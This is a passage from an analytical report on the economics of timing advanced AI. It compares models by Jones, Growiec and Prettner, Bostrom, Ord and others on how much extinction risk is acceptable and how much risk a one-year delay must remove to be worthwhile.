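Lowering the discount rate further widens the gap between the risk that is acceptable if AI reduces death rates and the risk that is acceptable if it doesn't. Jones lowers the rate, before accounting for deaths, from 1% to −0.45%, which can be negative because he subtracts the birth rate. For a singularity with a γ of 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same, but rises from 30% to 91% if AI halves them. The second result depends on permanently faster population growth, since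 Jones holds the birth rate fixed. In a simpler example with a constant number of births and no discounting, he finds that doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50%.

The acceptable risk also depends on how much value a larger population adds. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) assumes that AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year and calculates that a 52% risk is acceptable in exchange for a singularity. The acceptable risk drops to 36% if each doubling of the population adds the same amount of value, and to 8% if the value of extra people falls off faster than that.

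If AI would lengthen lives, a delay must remove more risk to be worthwhile. Suppose, as in Jones's model, that the worked example's 2% discount rate includes a 1% death rate, which AI would halve from the day of its launch. During a year of delay, an extra 0.5% of the population dies, and with a fixed birth rate the population stays 0.5% smaller forever. At a 3% risk, the break-even reduction under a time shift rises from 0.36 to 0.77 percentage points with log utility, and from 0.13 to 0.59 with a γ of 2. So if AI would save lives on that scale from the start, a high γ doesn't imply that a small reduction in risk would justify a delay.

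### Why another model justifies almost no risk

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a much more cautious conclusion than Jones. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. They compare an economy that grows 1.75% a year forever with one in which AI takes over and, if its goals match people's, produces growth of up to 40% a year. Their main case assumes 30% growth with AI, a 3% discount rate and a γ of 1.5. Under these assumptions, a planner acting for humanity should develop the AI only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. The limit is about 45% with log utility and about 0.001% with a γ of 2.

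Most of the difference from Jones comes from how Growiec and Prettner value life. They measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and they assume that life at that minimum has zero value. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum. At higher values of γ, this makes a year of life worth an extremely large amount of consumption. The last column below repeats their calculation with a life-year worth six years of consumption, as in the rest of the worked example.

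| γ | Implied value of a life-year, in years of consumption | Highest acceptable risk | The same if a life-year is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 7.8% |

At average American consumption, 430 years of consumption is about $26 million. Official American figures imply that a year of life is worth $355,000, or about six years of consumption. The claim that AI must be almost perfectly safe therefore doesn't follow from a γ of 1.5 alone. The value assumed for a year of life also affects another of the paper's results, which is that an AI certain to cause extinction eventually would be worth having only if people had at least 196 years first. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, 63 years would be enough.

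Their log case is less sensitive to this assumption and more relevant to a delay. Growiec and Prettner estimate that people should be willing to give up 87.5% of their consumption permanently to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Using six for the value of a life-year lowers this only to 80%. Yet in the same case, a 10% risk is well worth taking if the only alternative is to do without AI.

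### Accepting AI and delaying it are different choices

Even when launching AI on schedule is better than never launching it, delaying the launch to reduce the risk can be better still. In the worked example with log utility and a 10% risk, launching on schedule is worth 396 units and never launching is worth 350. If a year of safety work would lower the risk to 9%, launching a year later would be worth 399.5 units.

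Never launching gives up the whole boom, worth 90 units, while a year's delay under a time shift loses less than 2. This is why the highest acceptable risk in the worked example is about 20%, but the break-even for a delay is only 0.23 percentage points. Jones's 35% and Growiec and Prettner's 45% also don't measure how much risk a delay must remove. Someone who accepts those figures could still support a one-year pause that removes only a fraction of a percentage point of risk.

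Lowering the discount rate can raise or lower the highest acceptable risk, depending on how long fast growth lasts. In Growiec and Prettner's log-utility case, fast growth never ends, so lowering the rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the highest acceptable risk from 45% to 88%. In the worked example, the boom lasts only 30 years. Lowering the rate from 2% to 0.1% reduces the highest acceptable risk from 20% to 8%, because the boom then makes up a smaller share of the future's discounted value.

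At that rate, a 10% risk is already too high. The same is true at a 2% discount rate if γ is 2, where the break-even for a one-year delay under a time shift is slightly below zero. In either case, waiting loses nothing compared with launching too early, and the launch should wait until the risk has fallen far enough, however many years that takes.

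## What if the whole long-run future counts?

Even a discount rate of 0.1% a year makes everything more than about 10,000 years away count for almost nothing. Many philosophers reject any discounting of wellbeing. On the impersonal view, future people count in full, including those whose existence depends on the choice, and there could be an enormous number of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded in 2003 that lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same reasoning, a one-year delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by about one in a billion, or 0.0000001 percentage points. The break-even reduction in the worked example, which assumes a time shift and a 2% discount rate, is 0.23 percentage points, about two million times as large. Calculations below without a named source are original.

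Bostrom first estimated how many lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10 trillion stars whose energy nobody is using. If each star could support 10 billion people, every second of delay would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. A year is still a tiny share of the time available, because galaxies last for billions of years. If people live for 100 years each, one year of full settlement contains 10^21 lives and a billion years contains 10^30. A one-year delay therefore loses one billionth as many lives as a catastrophe that prevents settlement altogether. This ratio doesn't depend on how many people a star can support, because that number affects both losses equally.

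The expansion of the universe gives another, small reason to hurry, since it carries galaxies out of reach every year. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, estimates this loss at only about one part in five billion of humanity's potential each year.

Bostrom's calculation of this figure assumes that the delay shifts the future later without changing how good it is, and that nothing else is likely to destroy humanity during the wait. Both assumptions affect the result much more than the number of stars does.

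### Four ways to make the future worse

Ord compares long-run losses by drawing humanity's future as a curve. The height of the curve, v, is the value of humanity's existence at each moment, and the area under it is the value of the whole future, V. If the future lasts τ years and its average height is v̄, then V = v̄τ. The height is v₀ today and v_τ at the end. Ord doesn't discount, and he assumes that value at different times can be added up. When humanity ends on a fixed date, his formulas for small changes are as follows:

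| Change | What happens | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Everything happens d years later | (v_τ − v₀) · d |
| Slow-down | Progress runs a small fraction s slower for ever | s · (v_τ − v̄) · τ |
| Fixed loss | Every year is worth x less | x · τ |
| Proportional reduction | Every year is worth a small fraction s less | s · v̄ · τ |

A one-year delay adds a year at today's level of value and removes the last year of the future. Everything in between still happens, but a year later, so the cost depends on the value of those two years, not on how long the future lasts or how its value changes along the way.

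If progress ran 0.1% slower forever, humanity would be 1,000 years behind after a million years. This would barely reduce V if life had stopped improving long before then, because the average year would be about as good as the last one. If life improved steadily from near zero until the end, the average year would be half as good as the last, and the slow-down would reduce V by 0.1%.

A fixed loss, such as the destruction of a species or work of art, makes each later year worse by the same amount. The better the future is, the smaller this loss is as a share of V. A proportional reduction takes the same share of V however good or long the future is.

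Preventing a catastrophe also has that last property. In Ord's example, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% raises the expected value of the future by 1/80, or 1.25%. A proportional loss in that value is therefore offset by an equal proportional rise in the chance of survival. If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the chance of survival is 90%, so a proportional rise of 0.1% is a rise of 0.09 percentage points.

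For a species that lasts a million years, which is typical of mammals, Ord finds that a one-year shift matters about as much as a one-in-a-million change in the chance of survival. He assumes here that humanity spends most of its time at a high plateau, next to which today's level is negligible. On the same assumption, the break-evens at a 10% risk are:

| Length of the future | One-year delay, percentage points | Permanent 0.1% reduction, percentage points |
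|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 million years | 0.00009 | 0.09 |
| 1 billion years | 0.00000009 | 0.09 |

If humanity has 1,000 years left, losing one of them to a delay is as bad as making all of them 0.1% worse. If it has a billion years left, making all of them 0.1% worse is a million times as bad as losing one.

### A later arrival or a lower ceiling

The worked example needs one change before it can cover such long periods, since consumption can't grow for a million years. Suppose that it follows the same path until year 100, when people consume about 81 times as much as the average American today, and then stays at that level for a million years. Without discounting, the break-even at a 10% risk depends almost entirely on whether the delay changes that final level:

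| Effect of the delay | Break-even r*, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Time shift | 0.000015 |
| People are 7.7% poorer until they reach the same ceiling, four years late | 0.00006 |
| The ceiling itself is 7.7% lower | 0.70 |

The last figure would be the same for a billion-year future, because a 7.7% fall in consumption lowers yearly wellbeing by 0.08 out of 10.4, or about 0.8%, in every year that humanity exists. Under endless growth, by contrast, the fixed 0.08 became an ever smaller share of yearly wellbeing.

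A one-year delay seems unlikely to lower the ceiling. If physical limits set it, people who are 7.7% poorer in year 50 still face the same limits and eventually reach them. The purely economic cost of a delay is therefore probably recoverable over a million years, even if the economy stays behind for a century.

Political changes are more likely to have a permanent effect. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) disputes Bostrom's advice to concentrate on preventing existential catastrophe, because advanced AI could make some laws, values or distributions of power effectively permanent. Its example is a world government that would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but make the future 5% worse at all later times. Forming that government would preserve 95% of the future's value, compared with an expected 99% without it.

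The paper splits the effect of any action into two parts:

change in expected value = (P′ − P) · K + P′ · (K′ − K)

P is the probability of avoiding catastrophe without the action, and K is the value of the future in that case. P′ and K′ are the same quantities with the action. The action changes the expected value of the future by (P′ − P)K + P′(K′ − K). The first term comes from the change in risk, and the second from the change in how good the future is if humanity survives. Suppose a delay lowers the risk from 10% to 9%. If it also makes the surviving future 1% worse forever, the terms are 0.01K and −0.0091K, so the delay is barely worthwhile. If it makes the future 1.2% worse, the delay does more harm than good.

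The second part could also be positive. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists postponing advanced AI as one way to improve the long-run future, because people would have more time to deliberate before settling anything permanently. If the risk of catastrophe were 10%, a delay that made the future permanently 0.1% better would be worthwhile even if it raised that risk by 0.09 percentage points. But *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* notes that Chinese companies are more likely to have overtaken Western ones if advanced AI arrives later. Whether that would be a lasting gain or loss depends on what each country would do with its lead.

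Bostrom replies that if nearly all futures are either close to worthless or close to the best possible, small permanent differences hardly exist, and only the chance of reaching a good future matters. He suggests that many sufficiently good civilizations would eventually reach the best possible future. *Beyond Existential Risk* answers that an immortal dictator might know what is good and not care, and that groups with different values might divide the galaxies among themselves, which would allow any result between worthless and best.

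One in a billion is too precise a threshold, whichever side of this dispute is right. Suppose a delay had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the future 1% worse forever. The expected loss would be one part in a million, 1,000 times the loss Bostrom's reasoning assigns to the delay itself. An equal chance of a permanent 1% improvement would outweigh the loss from waiting by the same margin.

Some people think value has an upper limit, so that a billion happy centuries are hardly better than a million. On this view, the last year of a very long future adds less than an average year, which further lowers the break-even for a time shift. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a limit on value as intuitive but notes the awkward consequence that the best action today could depend on how well ancient societies or distant aliens lived.

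### Does progress bring the end closer?

A delay needs a different formula if humanity's end has no fixed date. Forethought's essay on advancing progress distinguishes two kinds of ending. The death of the sun, an asteroid or a supervolcano would come on the same date however advanced people were. Nuclear war, exhausted resources or a decaying civilization might come at a certain stage of development, so reaching that stage earlier would bring the end forward.

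In the second case, delaying all progress by a year also delays the end by a year. People live through every later stage exactly as they would have done, and they get one more year at today's standard of living. Ord's formula becomes

value gained from the delay = v₀ · d

In the notation used for the break-even, D now equals V, because the whole future survives intact. The "loss" is V − w − D, or −w, and the formula gives

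r* = −w / V

This is negative at every level of risk. With a million years at the worked example's ceiling, it comes to about −0.00006 percentage points. The number is tiny, but its sign counts against treating the long-run future as an argument for haste.

If q is the probability that progress would bring about the end, the expected cost of a one-year delay to all progress is

(1 − q) · v_τ − v₀

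If yearly wellbeing is 6 today and 10.4 at the ceiling, the delay is a gain once q exceeds 42%. If the last year of humanity's future would be 1,000 times as valuable as this one, perhaps because people had settled many planets, q would have to exceed 99.9%. So someone who expects such a future can favor a delay for this reason alone only if they are almost certain that progress will end that future.

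The essay leaves open which kind of ending is more likely. It also considers all kinds of progress together, whereas a halt to new AI models would delay only some kinds. If the technology that eventually destroys humanity needs advanced AI, the halt postpones the end. If it is an engineered disease that people could make without AI, the halt doesn't postpone the end, and AI that could have stopped it arrives a year later.

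### The risk of waiting another year

Suppose that humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out each year from causes other than AI, and that a successful launch would end this background risk, for example by preventing pandemics and wars. If the future is long enough, neither an extra year of ordinary life nor a slightly earlier boom matters much. What matters is the chance of reaching the safe future. An on-schedule launch reaches it with probability 1 − p. With a yearly background risk of m, a delayed launch reaches it with probability (1 − m)(1 − p + r). The two are equal when

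**r* = (1 − p) · m / (1 − m)**

If the risk of catastrophe from AI is 10% and the background risk is 0.1% a year, a one-year delay must remove 0.09 percentage points of AI risk to be worthwhile. Even a background risk this small raises Bostrom's threshold by a factor of about a million.

The same condition determines how long to wait. Another year of delay is worthwhile if the proportional increase in the chance of a successful launch exceeds the background risk. Lowering the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9% raises the chance of success from 90% to 91%, a proportional increase of 1.1%, which is 11 times the background risk. If safety research removed a fifth of the remaining risk every year, waiting would be worthwhile for about 14 years, until the risk had fallen from 10% to below 0.5%.

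With less background risk, the best wait is much longer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural disasters have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. If natural disasters were the only other danger, a one-year delay would break even by removing about 0.0001 percentage points of catastrophe risk, and the best wait would be about 44 years. These calculations treat the deaths of people alive today as negligible. Bostrom's later work counts only people alive now, and it often favors launching AI even when the risk is high.

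Most estimates of background risk are higher because they include dangers that people create. According to *High risk, low reward*, Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000 but the total risk of existential catastrophe at one in six. Spread evenly over the century, the total would be about 0.18% a year. But that total includes the risk from AI, which the background risk must leave out, so even the 0.1% used here may be too high.

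### If the danger never passes

A high background risk doesn't always strengthen the case for preventing a catastrophe now. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows this with a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century is worth the same amount, c, and humanity has the same probability h of dying out in each one. The expected value of the future is then

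c · (1 − h) / h

If the risk is 20% every century, the future is worth only four centuries. Removing this century's risk would add only one more, because humanity would face the same risk in the next. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point, from 20% to 19%, is worth five years. Bostrom's figure for a one-point reduction was over 10 million years.

These values would be higher if later centuries were better, but the problem would remain. Suppose the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth half of the first century if the risk is 20% per century, but 50 times the first century if it is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of time, those values rise to 4.5 and almost 50,000 times the first century. People who think humanity will always be in great danger should therefore put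 less value on preventing any one disaster than people who think it is fairly safe.

The most promising reply is that humanity is passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, after which the risk will be much lower. In Thorstad's calculations, if the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then drops to 0.1% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If it drops to 0.01%, the cut is worth 160 centuries. But if the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the cut is worth only a tenth of a century, because humanity probably won't survive the period anyway.

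Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. Hopes that humanity will become wiser are vague, and settling other planets would protect people from asteroids but not obviously from hostile AI or engineered diseases, which could spread between planets. *High risk, low reward* also criticizes an economic argument from an early draft by Aschenbrenner, that rich societies will spend enough on safety to drive the risk towards zero. New technology may cause more of the danger than consumption does, and safety research can itself be dangerous, since a technology for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it. Governments may also spend too little on safety.

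Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model withstands this criticism. In it, new technology makes the world more dangerous unless people give up some consumption for safety. As people get richer, they lose less by giving up a little consumption and have more to protect. With good enough policy, the yearly risk can rise and then fall quickly enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. This makes a time of perils plausible, but only if governments act on those incentives.

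Their paper also explains why slower progress can be dangerous. If each level of technology carries its own yearly risk, staying longer at a dangerous level adds to the total risk, and stopping there forever makes a catastrophe certain. In the abstract of a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that risk is typically lowest when growth is above zero, and that the safest rate may be high.

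Launching AI in the worked example is a different sort of danger, a single risky experiment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that changing only the date of such an experiment doesn't change its risk. A delay lowers the risk only if people use the time to make the launch safer. Their results for overall progress also may not hold when safety improves on its own schedule. In one of their examples, safety measures improve at a fixed pace while technology makes the world more dangerous. Humanity can survive if technology advances slowly enough, but speeding it up makes a catastrophe certain. Supporters of an AI delay who want safety research to catch up have something like this in mind.

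### Which dangers would AI remove?

Thorstad deliberately sets aside the possibility that AI itself would end the time of perils. For a one-year delay, this possibility matters more than the total background risk. The delay does harm by prolonging any danger that AI would remove, since the extra year of exposure could forfeit a long and safe future. Danger that would remain after the launch only acts like a higher discount rate.

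The table applies this to the worked example with a time shift, a 10% risk of catastrophe and no pure time preference. Ordinary growth again continues as long as humanity survives. The last three columns give the break-even in percentage points.

| Yearly background risk | AI removes all of it | AI removes half | AI removes none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 (natural disasters only) | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | Near zero |
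| 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.22% (20% per century) | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.13 |

At a background risk of 0.1%, the delay must remove about 17 times as much catastrophe risk to be worth its cost if AI would eliminate the background risk as it would if AI left that risk in place. Two people who agree on how likely humanity is to survive the century without AI can therefore disagree about the delay if only one of them expects AI to stop wars and pandemics.

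The 1% row may be relevant just before the most advanced AI arrives. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* suggests that early AI could make engineered pandemics more likely before later systems can prevent them, and that the great powers may be more likely to fight while they compete for the lead. A halt to new models would leave existing ones in use, so it could prolong the danger they create. It could also reduce the competition, which would make the year of delay safer than the table assumes.

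AI might also add a lasting danger even if its launch went well, for instance by making powerful weapons easier to build. If AI doubled a background risk of 0.1% a year, the break-even would be about −0.07 points. The delay would then be worthwhile even without any safety research, because humanity would get another year at the lower risk.

Discounting barely changes how much a danger that AI would remove adds to the break-even. At a 2% discount rate, an additional 0.1% background risk that AI would end raises the worked example's break-even from 0.23 to 0.32 percentage points. The increase is the same 0.09 points without discounting, because a year of danger threatens the whole future after it, whatever that future is worth.

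## What if only people alive today count?

On the person-affecting view, the only effects that count are those on people who exist now or will exist anyway. Bostrom's 2003 case for accepting very long delays rested on the vast number of people who might live later. If those people don't count, the greatest harm from a delay may be that people die while they wait for AI that could have saved them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) works out what this implies. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cure aging and disease, a year's delay would deprive many of them of centuries of life.

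Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The operation may be fatal, but a patient who waits for a better surgeon may die first. Calculations below without a named source were made for this report.

### Forty years or 1,400

The average person alive now has about 40 years left. Bostrom gets this by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of about 73 and rounding. He assumes that superintelligence could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives people a longer expected life when

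(1 − p) · 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk of catastrophe (p) below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and other deaths unrelated to aging. But using a million years instead would raise the limit only from 97% to just under 100%. The result depends much more on whether superintelligence can stop aging at all, which Bostrom assumes, than on the exact number of years.

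### The best time to launch

People could also launch later, when AI is safer. Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, and finds the delay that gives people alive today the longest expected life. The table shows some of his results without discounting.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
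|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best only when the risk is high and falls fairly slowly. If safety work removes 90% of the remaining risk each year, almost all of it is gone within two years, so there is little reason to wait longer. If safety work removes only 1% a year, waiting usually loses more lives than it saves.

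Safety research may speed up once developers have the finished system to study. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, superintelligence is ready today and carries a 20% risk. Safety work reduces that risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the following year and 5% a year for some time after that. The best pause is 1.3 years, which lowers the risk to about 10.5%. Bostrom therefore advises developing the technology quickly and being ready to pause briefly just before deploying it.

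### From the best delay to the break-even

The best moment to launch comes when a little more waiting would bring exactly as much as it costs. Bostrom's formula for that moment therefore contains the break-even too. It uses these quantities:

- m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40 or 2.5%.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or 0.07%.
- ρ is the discount rate.
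- q₀ and q₁ are how good a year of life is before and after the launch.
- A = q₀/(m₀ + ρ) is the value of a person's remaining life without AI, which is 40 years if nobody discounts.
- C = q₁/(m₁ + ρ) is the value of a person's life after a successful launch, which is 1,400 years if nobody discounts and q₁ = q₀ = 1.

If B stands for m₀ + ρ, a launch after t years is worth

A(1 − e^(−Bt)) + C · e^(−Bt) · (1 − p)

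The first part is ordinary life up to the launch. The second is life after a successful launch, reduced by discounting and by the chance of dying before it comes. If safety work shrinks the risk at a yearly rate s, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p = B(C − A) / [C(B + s)]

Multiplying both sides by B + s and moving Bp to the right gives

s · p = B(1 − p − A/C)

The left side is the number of percentage points by which the risk falls in a year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk falls faster than the right side, so

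**yearly break-even = (m₀ + ρ)(1 − p − A/C)**

With a 20% risk and no discounting, the break-even is 0.025 × (1 − 0.20 − 40/1,400) = 0.0193, or about 1.9 percentage points. Compounding over a full year's delay barely changes it. The next table gives the break-even under other assumptions, in percentage points.

| Risk of catastrophe | No discounting, life equally good after AI | ρ = 3%, equally good | ρ = 3%, twice as good | ρ = 3%, ten times as good |
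|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| 20% | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 1.2 | −0.3 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

At a 10% risk, even the lowest of these figures is about eight times the worked example's 0.23 points under a time shift. Without discounting, a one-year delay isn't worthwhile if the risk is below 2.4%, even if the delay makes AI completely safe.

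The last two columns depend on very large improvements in people's lives. With log utility, and counting only wealth, people would have to consume about 400 times as much as they do today for a year to be twice as good. In the worked example, a year is only 1.5 times as good after 30 years of boom, whereas in Bostrom's model life is better from launch day. Better health could make up some of the difference, but a tenfold improvement on the first day is hard to believe.

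Bostrom also allows for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining years or kills them, so he uses estimates from health economics to count each extra year for a little less than the one before. At a 20% risk, a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after AI, this roughly halves the break-even, from 2.9 to 1.5 points. Part of that drop is artificial, because the calculation counts only future years and so values next year as though it were the first year of a person's life.

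### Why discounting can push either way

Since (m₀ + ρ) times A is simply q₀, the break-even also equals

(m₀ + ρ)(1 − p) − (q₀/q₁)(m₁ + ρ)

The first term is what people lose by reaching life after AI a year later, or by dying before it begins. The second is the value of the ordinary year that people get in the meantime, as a share of the value of life after AI.

Raising the discount rate by one percentage point adds 1 − p points to the first term and q₀/q₁ points to the second. At a 20% risk, the first term rises by 0.8 points. The second rises by a full point if life after AI is no better than life now, which lowers the break-even, and by half a point if life after AI is twice as good, which raises it. The effect changes direction when life after AI is 1.25 times as good as life now.

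Impatient people care less about gaining extra centuries of life, which come late, and more about surviving the next few decades, which launching AI puts at risk. But they also want the better life AI would bring to come sooner, because it would start right away.

Bostrom finds that when life after AI is twice as good, a higher discount rate can either shorten or lengthen the best delay. If the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the best delay from 7.7 to 5.7 years. If the risk starts at 80% and safety work removes only a hundredth of it each year, the same change lengthens the best delay from 22 to 31 years.

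### How many people would die during the delay?

The 2.5% annual death rate in this model is more than three times the real one. The world has about 8.2 billion people, and 170,000 die each day, which is about 0.76% of the population a year. Bostrom gets 2.5% by assuming that people have 40 years left on average and that their risk of death never changes. In reality the risk is low for most of life and then climbs steeply. Today's population is fairly young, so few people die in any one year even though the average person has 40 years left.

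For a one-year delay, only deaths during that year matter. With a 20% risk and no discounting, replacing 2.5% with 0.76% in the second form of the formula gives 0.0076 × 0.8 − 0.0007 = 0.0054. This lowers the break-even from 1.9 to about 0.5 percentage points.

| Assumptions, at a 20% risk | Break-even if 2.5% die | Break-even if 0.76% die |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting, life equally good after AI | 1.9 | 0.5 |
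| ρ = 3%, equally good | 1.3 | −0.1 |
| ρ = 3%, twice as good | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| ρ = 3%, ten times as good | 4.1 | 2.7 |

In the last two rows most of the remaining break-even comes from impatience for a better life, not from deaths during the delay.

The best delay also becomes much longer. With a 20% risk that shrinks by a tenth each year, the best delay was eight months at the higher death rate. At a death rate of 0.76%, it would be about 11 years, or somewhat less because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. For delays of several decades, Bostrom's constant rate is a better approximation.

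Bostrom uses both the 170,000 deaths a day and the 2.5% rate but doesn't reconcile them. He comes closest in a section on how the death rate might change once superintelligence is ready but not yet deployed, though he doesn't correct the starting figure there. Doubling the rate to 5% shortens the best pause slightly, and cutting it to 0.07% lengthens the pause, though not dramatically at a 3% discount rate. The best pause ends at about the same point over a wide range of death rates because the model assumes that safety work removes risk very quickly at first and then more slowly.

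Slow medical progress after the launch would not change the number of extra deaths from a delay much. If new treatments took ten years to reach people, a one-year delay would still make everyone wait one year longer for them, and the extra deaths would come a decade from now instead of during the delay.

### Old and young people

The break-even averages half a percentage point but varies widely between people, because most deaths are among the old or ill. If launching on schedule carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and without discounting, the break-even for someone with a 5% chance of dying in the next year is about 4 points. Someone whose chance is above 20% would want the launch on schedule even if a year's delay made AI completely safe, because they are more likely to die during the wait than from the launch.

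For a healthy 20-year-old, the break-even risk reduction is slightly below zero. In Bostrom's model, AI gives everyone the death rate this person already has, so the 20-year-old loses no expected life by waiting a year and puts off the risk of catastrophe for that year. Most people's break-even is below the average, so a majority could gain from a delay that shortens average life expectancy.

Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict. Those who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and often less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch. Under most moral views that give extra weight to people who are worse off, the best launch date is also earlier.

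One exception is the idea that a life is complete at about 70. If so, an early launch would threaten the young, who haven't had their full share, and offer little to the old. Bostrom rejects this idea because the usual reasons for not wanting to live much longer, such as pain and loneliness, might disappear if AI restored people's health. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health, so most valued their time highly even when ill.

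Who decides may also matter. Bostrom points out that if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have its own reasons to wait, and a delay could go on indefinitely.

### The same choice in money

A delay costs living people income as well as years of life. Jones's figure of $100,000 per person for avoiding a 1% risk of death allows a rough comparison. Suppose that a delay costs the average American 8% of $40,000 in consumption, or $3,200, for one year. The delay makes up for this loss if it lowers the risk by about 0.03 percentage points. If people lose $3,200 a year for 40 years, the total is $128,000, and the delay must lower the risk by about 1.3 points. Newer official figures for the value of a life and for consumption give almost the same results.

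This comparison leaves out the benefit of living another year before a dangerous launch. If the risk is 10% and a year of life is worth $250,000, that benefit is worth $25,000 in expectation, far more than one year's lost consumption. Including it lowers the two break-evens to about −0.2 and 1.0 percentage points. If AI would make people richer but not lengthen their lives, someone who counts only people alive today could support a delay that removes very little risk, unless the income loss lasts for decades.

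If AI would prevent nearly all deaths soon after its launch, the deaths during a one-year delay would be a much larger cost than the lost income. At Jones's price, avoiding a 0.76% chance of dying is worth $76,000, about 24 times the $3,200 of income lost in that year.

Jones uses the same value of life to ask how much people should spend on safety if AI is coming anyway. In the model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which humanity faces a single 1% risk of extinction. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The risk-aversion coefficient (γ) is 2, and people give no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, Jones finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year. If they also cared about a future population the size of today's, whose lives were twice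 as valuable, the figure would be 29.5%.

Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen values. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2%, for example, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. In a later version of the paper, Jones says more cautiously that the spending "can be justified".

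The 15.8% figure appears too high on the paper's own assumptions. Spending that share of GDP every year for ten years would total about 1.6 years of GDP, but Jones values removing all of the avoidable risk, half a percentage point, at only about 0.6 years of GDP. The equation seems to compare the cost of one year's spending with the safety gained from ten years of it. Counting all ten years' cost makes the best amount to spend zero at a 1% risk, and spending becomes worthwhile only when the risk exceeds about 2.4%.

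At a 10% risk, the corrected answer is again 15.8% of GDP, because the tenfold increase in risk offsets the tenfold increase in cost. At a 5% risk, it is 8.3%. So heavy spending on safety still makes sense for someone who cares only about people alive today, if they accept the median estimates of 5% or 10% from the survey of AI researchers. The random runs use the same equation, so their average is probably also too high.

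### What else do living people want?

Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong objected that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Jan Kulveit wrote that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favors a later launch and concern for aging parents an earlier one, so love of family may have little effect overall. He agreed that people want the world to go on, but said that concern belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside.

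If people alive today also want humanity to continue, the break-even can be much lower. With a 20% risk, no discounting and the real death rate, it halves from 0.54 to 0.27 points if they value humanity's future as much as their own 1,400 years of extra life. If they value it ten times as much as those years, the break-even is about 0.05 points.

One commenter reran Bostrom's model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and shrinks by a tenth each year, they would accept a delay of 11 years instead of eight months. The longer delay reduces their life expectancy from 1,120 to 1,008 years and the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%.

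Commenters disagreed about how strong this wish is. One thought that people care quite strongly about humanity's future and pointed to climate policy and nuclear waste storage, which governments plan decades or centuries ahead. Another answered that birth rates are falling and people keep burning cheap fossil fuels, and cited a survey in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it most directly. Bostrom added that governments spend much less on the distant future than on services for people alive now. Such behavior shows that most people don't give future generations full weight, but even a modest concern for them can lower the break-even considerably.

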